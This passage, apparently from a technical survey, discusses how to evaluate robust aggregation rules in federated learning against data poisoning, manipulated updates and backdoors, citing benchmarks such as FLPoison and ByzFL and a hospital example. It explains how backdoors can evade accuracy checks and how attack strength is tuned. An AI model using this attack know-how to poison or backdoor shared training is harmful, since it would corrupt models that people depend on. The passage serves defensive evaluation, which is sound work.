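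Differences between participants' data can have an even larger effect. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 17 defences against 15 attacks in *SoK*. On handwritten digits, with one gradient per report, the coordinate-wise median averaged 91.9 percent accuracy over eight attacks that manipulate updates. That average fell to 52.3 percent when the participants' data differed.

Testers need both crude and sophisticated attacks. Khan and colleagues recommend attacks tailored to the defence, which can expose weaknesses such as FLTrust's when its clean data is unbalanced. But in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, random noise and reversed gradients were among the most damaging attacks on average, because many defences had no robust statistic to stop them. A sophisticated attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. One that keeps malicious updates within the spread of honest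 ones lowered average accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 71.2 to 70.1 percent, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the formula that sets the attack's strength.

A defence's accuracy without an attack matters because most runs may never face one. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) measured this on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 participants whose data differed. The plain mean and the trimmed mean both reached 86.6 percent, Multi-Krum 86.2, the median 84.2, Bulyan 81.1 and Krum 46.9. *Resilient Federated Chain* (2026), which tests aggregation rules in a blockchain-based system, also found that non-robust rules were the most accurate when nobody attacked.

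Random seeds determine the starting parameters and the order of the data, among other things. Parsa and colleagues report one accuracy of 68.8 percent, plus or minus 14.5 points, so a single run could easily have given 55 or 83 percent.

### How many participants an attacker can control

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that the usual assumption of 20 to 50 percent dishonest participants is unrealistic for companies that train models on customers' phones. For a keyboard app with a billion installations, 25 percent would mean 250 million phones. An attacker who wants to manipulate updates has to break into each phone and keep control of it, so the researchers put the practical limit at 0.01 percent of participants. The limit they give for attackers who only corrupt the data on a phone is 0.1 percent.

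The paper's experiments tested these shares with handwritten characters divided among 34,000 participants, CIFAR-10 among 1,000 and shopping records among 5,000. The server sampled 25 to 50 participants per round for 500 to 1,000 rounds, and the attacks included new ones stronger than those already published. With the plain mean, corrupted data at a 0.1 percent share lowered accuracy by 2.0, 1.5 and 0.1 points on the three datasets. Manipulated updates at 0.01 percent lowered it by 10.0, 3.7 and 9.0 points. These figures come from the paper's introduction, but its detailed results for the handwritten characters show losses of about 5 points for corrupted data and 2 for manipulated updates.

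Robust rules did better. Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean and simple clipping of each update's length lost less than one point in most settings, even with 1 percent of participants compromised. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that clipping is enough in production, since it takes about as little computation as averaging. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1 percent of participants compromised, clipping lost less than 5 points, and the other two rules lost nothing.

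The evidence for the plain mean is weaker than it looks. If 0.01 percent of participants are compromised and each round selects 50, a run of 500 rounds selects a compromised participant 2.5 times on average, and about nine runs in ten do so at least once. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that a single manipulated update can then ruin a plain average. But they score each run by its highest accuracy in any round, so the result partly reflects how far training got before the first bad update. An operator who saves earlier versions of the model and notices the collapse could still use one of them.

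The argument also depends on the size of the population. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a cheap phone costs about \$25, so 0.01 percent of a billion phones would cost \$2.5 million, not counting engineers' pay for running the attack. For an app with 100,000 users, the same share is ten phones, or \$250, and a 20 percent share would cost \$500,000. They also assume that the company can keep out fake accounts, which may not be possible in an open training run.

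For collaborations among companies or hospitals, Shejwalkar and colleagues consider manipulated updates implausible, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. They therefore tested only corrupted data from a small share of the members' customers or patients, which had no effect even when the updates were combined with a plain mean. The twelve hospitals cannot rely on this result, because the bug in their shared labelling software would corrupt the data of four whole hospitals.

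Later work has supported part of the argument. Khan and colleagues, two of whom worked on the earlier paper, trained a language model on posts by 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions. With 50 users sampled per round, an attack had no effect on training with the plain mean. The team still recommends defences that work in both large populations and small collaborations. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, object that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered only cases where a tiny share of participants was compromised, and offered no theory.

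### When only the labels are wrong

Peng and colleagues study participants who run the correct software on data with wrong labels. Let $\delta$ be the share of such participants, $\bar g$ the honest average and $\bar p$ the average of the mislabelled participants' gradients. The error of the plain mean is

$$(1-\delta)\,\bar g + \delta\,\bar p - \bar g = \delta\,(\bar p - \bar g).$$

If no mislabelled gradient is further than $A$ from the honest average, the plain mean's error is at most $\delta A$. A robust rule's error instead depends on $\xi$, the largest distance of any honest gradient from the honest average. Peng and colleagues prove that the plain mean leaves a permanent error of order $\delta^2 A^2$, and that no algorithm that ignores participants' identities can guarantee less than $\delta^2 \min(A^2, \xi^2)/8$. When $A$ is no larger than about $\xi$, the plain mean is therefore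 within a constant factor of the best such algorithm.

The distance $A$ is limited because a wrong label can change a gradient only so much. In a linear classifier, the gradient from one image is its pixel values multiplied, for each class, by a factor between $-1$ and 1. A wrong label changes these factors, but they stay within that range. The honest distance $\xi$ is about as large as $A$ when each participant holds images of a single class.

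Peng and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits with ten workers, one of which reversed its labels (0 became 9, 1 became 8 and so on). The table shows accuracy in percent for four of the rules. LFighter, a defence designed for wrong labels, groups similar updates and discards the group that appears to come from mislabelled data.

| Workers' data | Labels reversed | Plain mean | Trimmed mean | Centered clipping | LFighter |
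|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly similar | all | 94.2 | 93.7 | 93.8 | 94.4 |
| Different | all | 83.3 | 80.5 | 83.1 | 94.5 |
| Very different | all | 85.1 | 72.6 | 82.8 | 81.6 |
| Very different | none | 94.6 | 80.1 | 91.6 | 86.8 |

In the first row, the plain mean does as well as the defences, so an easy dataset is a poor test. Reporting only a new rule's results on such a dataset could make the rule seem to provide robustness that it does not. With very different data, the plain mean beats the other rules, but the trimmed mean had already lost about 14 points before any attack because it discards honest updates. In the second row, LFighter beats the plain mean by 11 points, so the title of Peng and colleagues' paper holds only under some conditions.

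Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They asked whether protection against arbitrary messages is excessive if participants can only corrupt their data. For a class of losses that includes strongly convex ones, they prove that $f$ participants with corrupted data can force an excess loss of order

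$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{G^2}{\mu},$$

where $\mu$ measures how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. The trimmed mean with worker momentum achieves an error of this order even when the $f$ participants can send anything. Protection against the stronger threat therefore does not increase the final error, apart from constant factors. It may take more rounds, because the proven training time grows with the condition number $L/\mu$ and the lower bound for noisy gradients does not.

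The two results are compatible because they allow different kinds of corruption. Farhadkhani and colleagues let the corrupted data be anything, so neither $A$ nor the error of the plain mean has a limit. If a hospital's scanner exports pixel values 1,000 times too large, its gradient can be about 1,000 times too long even though its labels are right. The plain mean is a reasonable choice only if the operator can rule out every kind of corruption except wrong labels. Clipping each update would guard against a broken scanner with little extra computation.

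Corruption may also affect a small part of everyone's data. If each participant has $b$ corrupted examples out of $m$, Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that the best possible error gains a term of order $\frac{b}{m}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the gradient from a single example. They conclude that when participants' data differ, fully corrupting 10 percent of the participants does more harm than corrupting 10 percent of everyone's data. By their formulas, this is true only if $G^2$ is larger than $\sigma^2$.

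### Behaviour that accuracy does not reveal

An attacker may try to plant a backdoor, which makes a model fail on chosen inputs but work well otherwise. For example, a model might classify images correctly unless they contain a small mark, in which case it always gives the answer the attacker chose. Attackers have a reason to preserve ordinary accuracy, since a drop would make someone look for the cause.

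Suppose a fracture model misses every fracture on X-rays that carry a certain mark, and one test image in 1,000 carries it. Accuracy falls by at most 0.1 points, which is easy to mistake for the variation between random seeds. If no test image carries the mark, accuracy does not change. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, one simple backdoor worked on 73 percent of the marked digits, averaged over the defences, while ordinary accuracy was 94.2 percent, compared with 95.1 percent without an attack. On CIFAR-10 the backdoor worked 74 percent of the time and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points.

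The guarantees for robust aggregation do not rule out a backdoor. They ensure that the average loss over honest participants' data is nearly flat at the final model. If no honest participant has marked images, models with and without the backdoor can both meet that condition.

The robustness coefficient $\kappa$ limits the size of each round's error but not its direction, so the error can still plant a backdoor. If many honest participants held correctly labelled images bearing the backdoor's mark, the honest loss would include those images, and the participants' updates would work against the backdoor.

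Shejwalkar and colleagues measured only general accuracy, so their findings do not extend to backdoors either. They note that simple mislabelling can plant a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences, even though the same kind of attack does not affect the general accuracy of an undefended system.

A tester can plant a backdoor on purpose and measure the attack success rate, the share of marked inputs on which it works. A low rate shows that the defence stopped this backdoor, but a different one may succeed.

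### Open test frameworks

Most researchers have written their own test code, which makes their results hard to compare. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source library in which a single configuration file sets the number of Byzantine participants, how much the participants' data differ, the aggregation rules and the attacks. It includes the trimmed mean, the median, Multi-Krum, centred clipping, bucketing and nearest neighbour mixing. For two attacks, the library searches for the strength that moves the rule's output furthest from the honest average, so that the test doesn't depend on badly chosen attack settings.

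ByzFL records the highest accuracy a rule reaches under each attack and reports the lowest of these figures. In one example with ten honest and two Byzantine participants holding very different data, the trimmed mean did well under one attack but lost accuracy under two others. An average would partly hide those losses. A run that peaks at 90 percent and ends at 20 percent still counts as 90, so a tester should also record the final accuracy.

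Li, Ngai and colleagues (2022) had already released a similar suite in *Blades* and described it as extensible. But González and colleagues say that its code reproduces the original experiments and is not designed for others to build on. They add that general federated learning platforms, such as Flower and FedML, have no built-in support for simulating Byzantine attacks.

Zhang and colleagues' FLPoison benchmark covers 2,040 combinations of attack, defence, dataset, training method and data distribution across participants. They conclude that almost no defence is robust when participants' data differ. Attacks that manipulate updates did more damage when participants reported after every gradient step, while most backdoors worked better when participants took several steps before reporting. Testing with only one of these training methods would therefore understate one of the two threats.

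Zhang and colleagues also combine accuracy and backdoor resistance in one score. They divide accuracy under attack by accuracy without an attack, then add one minus the attack success rate, so a perfect defence scores 2. Only Multi-Krum and FLAME reached about 1.75. FLAME groups updates by direction, clips them and adds noise. The score can hide important differences, because a model with full accuracy and a backdoor that works a quarter of the time scores 1.75, as does a model with no backdoor that has lost a quarter of its accuracy.

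*Resilient Federated Chain* compared aggregation rules when one group of participants mislabelled its data. Most of the robust rules did about as well as they did without an attack, while the plain mean got worse. Peng and colleagues found the opposite when data differed greatly between participants, so an operator should test a defence with data divided as it will be in the real system.

### Reading one results table

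The figures below come from the FLPoison results for handwritten digits, with participants reporting after every gradient step. Each is an average over seven attacks that corrupt data, six of which plant backdoors.

| Rule | Accuracy, similar data | Attack success, similar data | Accuracy, different data | Attack success, different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 95.2% | 77.7% | 94.7% | 62.5% |
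| Trimmed mean | 94.8% | 74.7% | 93.2% | 58.4% |
| Median | 95.4% | 21.1% | 74.9% | 39.3% |
| Krum | 94.5% | 11.7% | 75.7% | 39.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 96.4% | 11.8% | 81.6% | 44.4% |
| Bulyan | 96.2% | 10.6% | 77.7% | 22.1% |
| FLTrust | 97.4% | 20.1% | 89.5% | 20.4% |

Judging by the table, accuracy is a poor guide to whether a rule stops backdoors. When participants' data are similar, the seven rules' accuracies are within three points of each other, but attack success ranges from 10.6 to 77.7 percent. The trimmed mean, which has the best proven coefficient of the common rules, stopped these attacks hardly better than the plain mean. Krum, Multi-Krum and the median let more attacks through and were much less accurate when participants' data differed.

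Bulyan's lead of 1.7 points over Krum on similar data could be due to chance, and the table gives no spread to check this. It is also unclear why Krum's accuracy fell to 75.7 percent with different data. The attacks may have caused the drop, or Krum may have discarded too many honest updates, as it did on CIFAR-10 without any attack. A column for runs without an attack would help to separate the two causes.

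Attacks on Krum succeeded 11.7 percent of the time on average, but six attacks that never work and one that works 82 percent of the time would give the same average. FLTrust has the best combination of accuracy and backdoor resistance when participants' data differ, but its server had clean examples similar to their data, and the twelve hospitals may not have such examples. Results on digits are also a poor guide to how well the method would work on X-rays.
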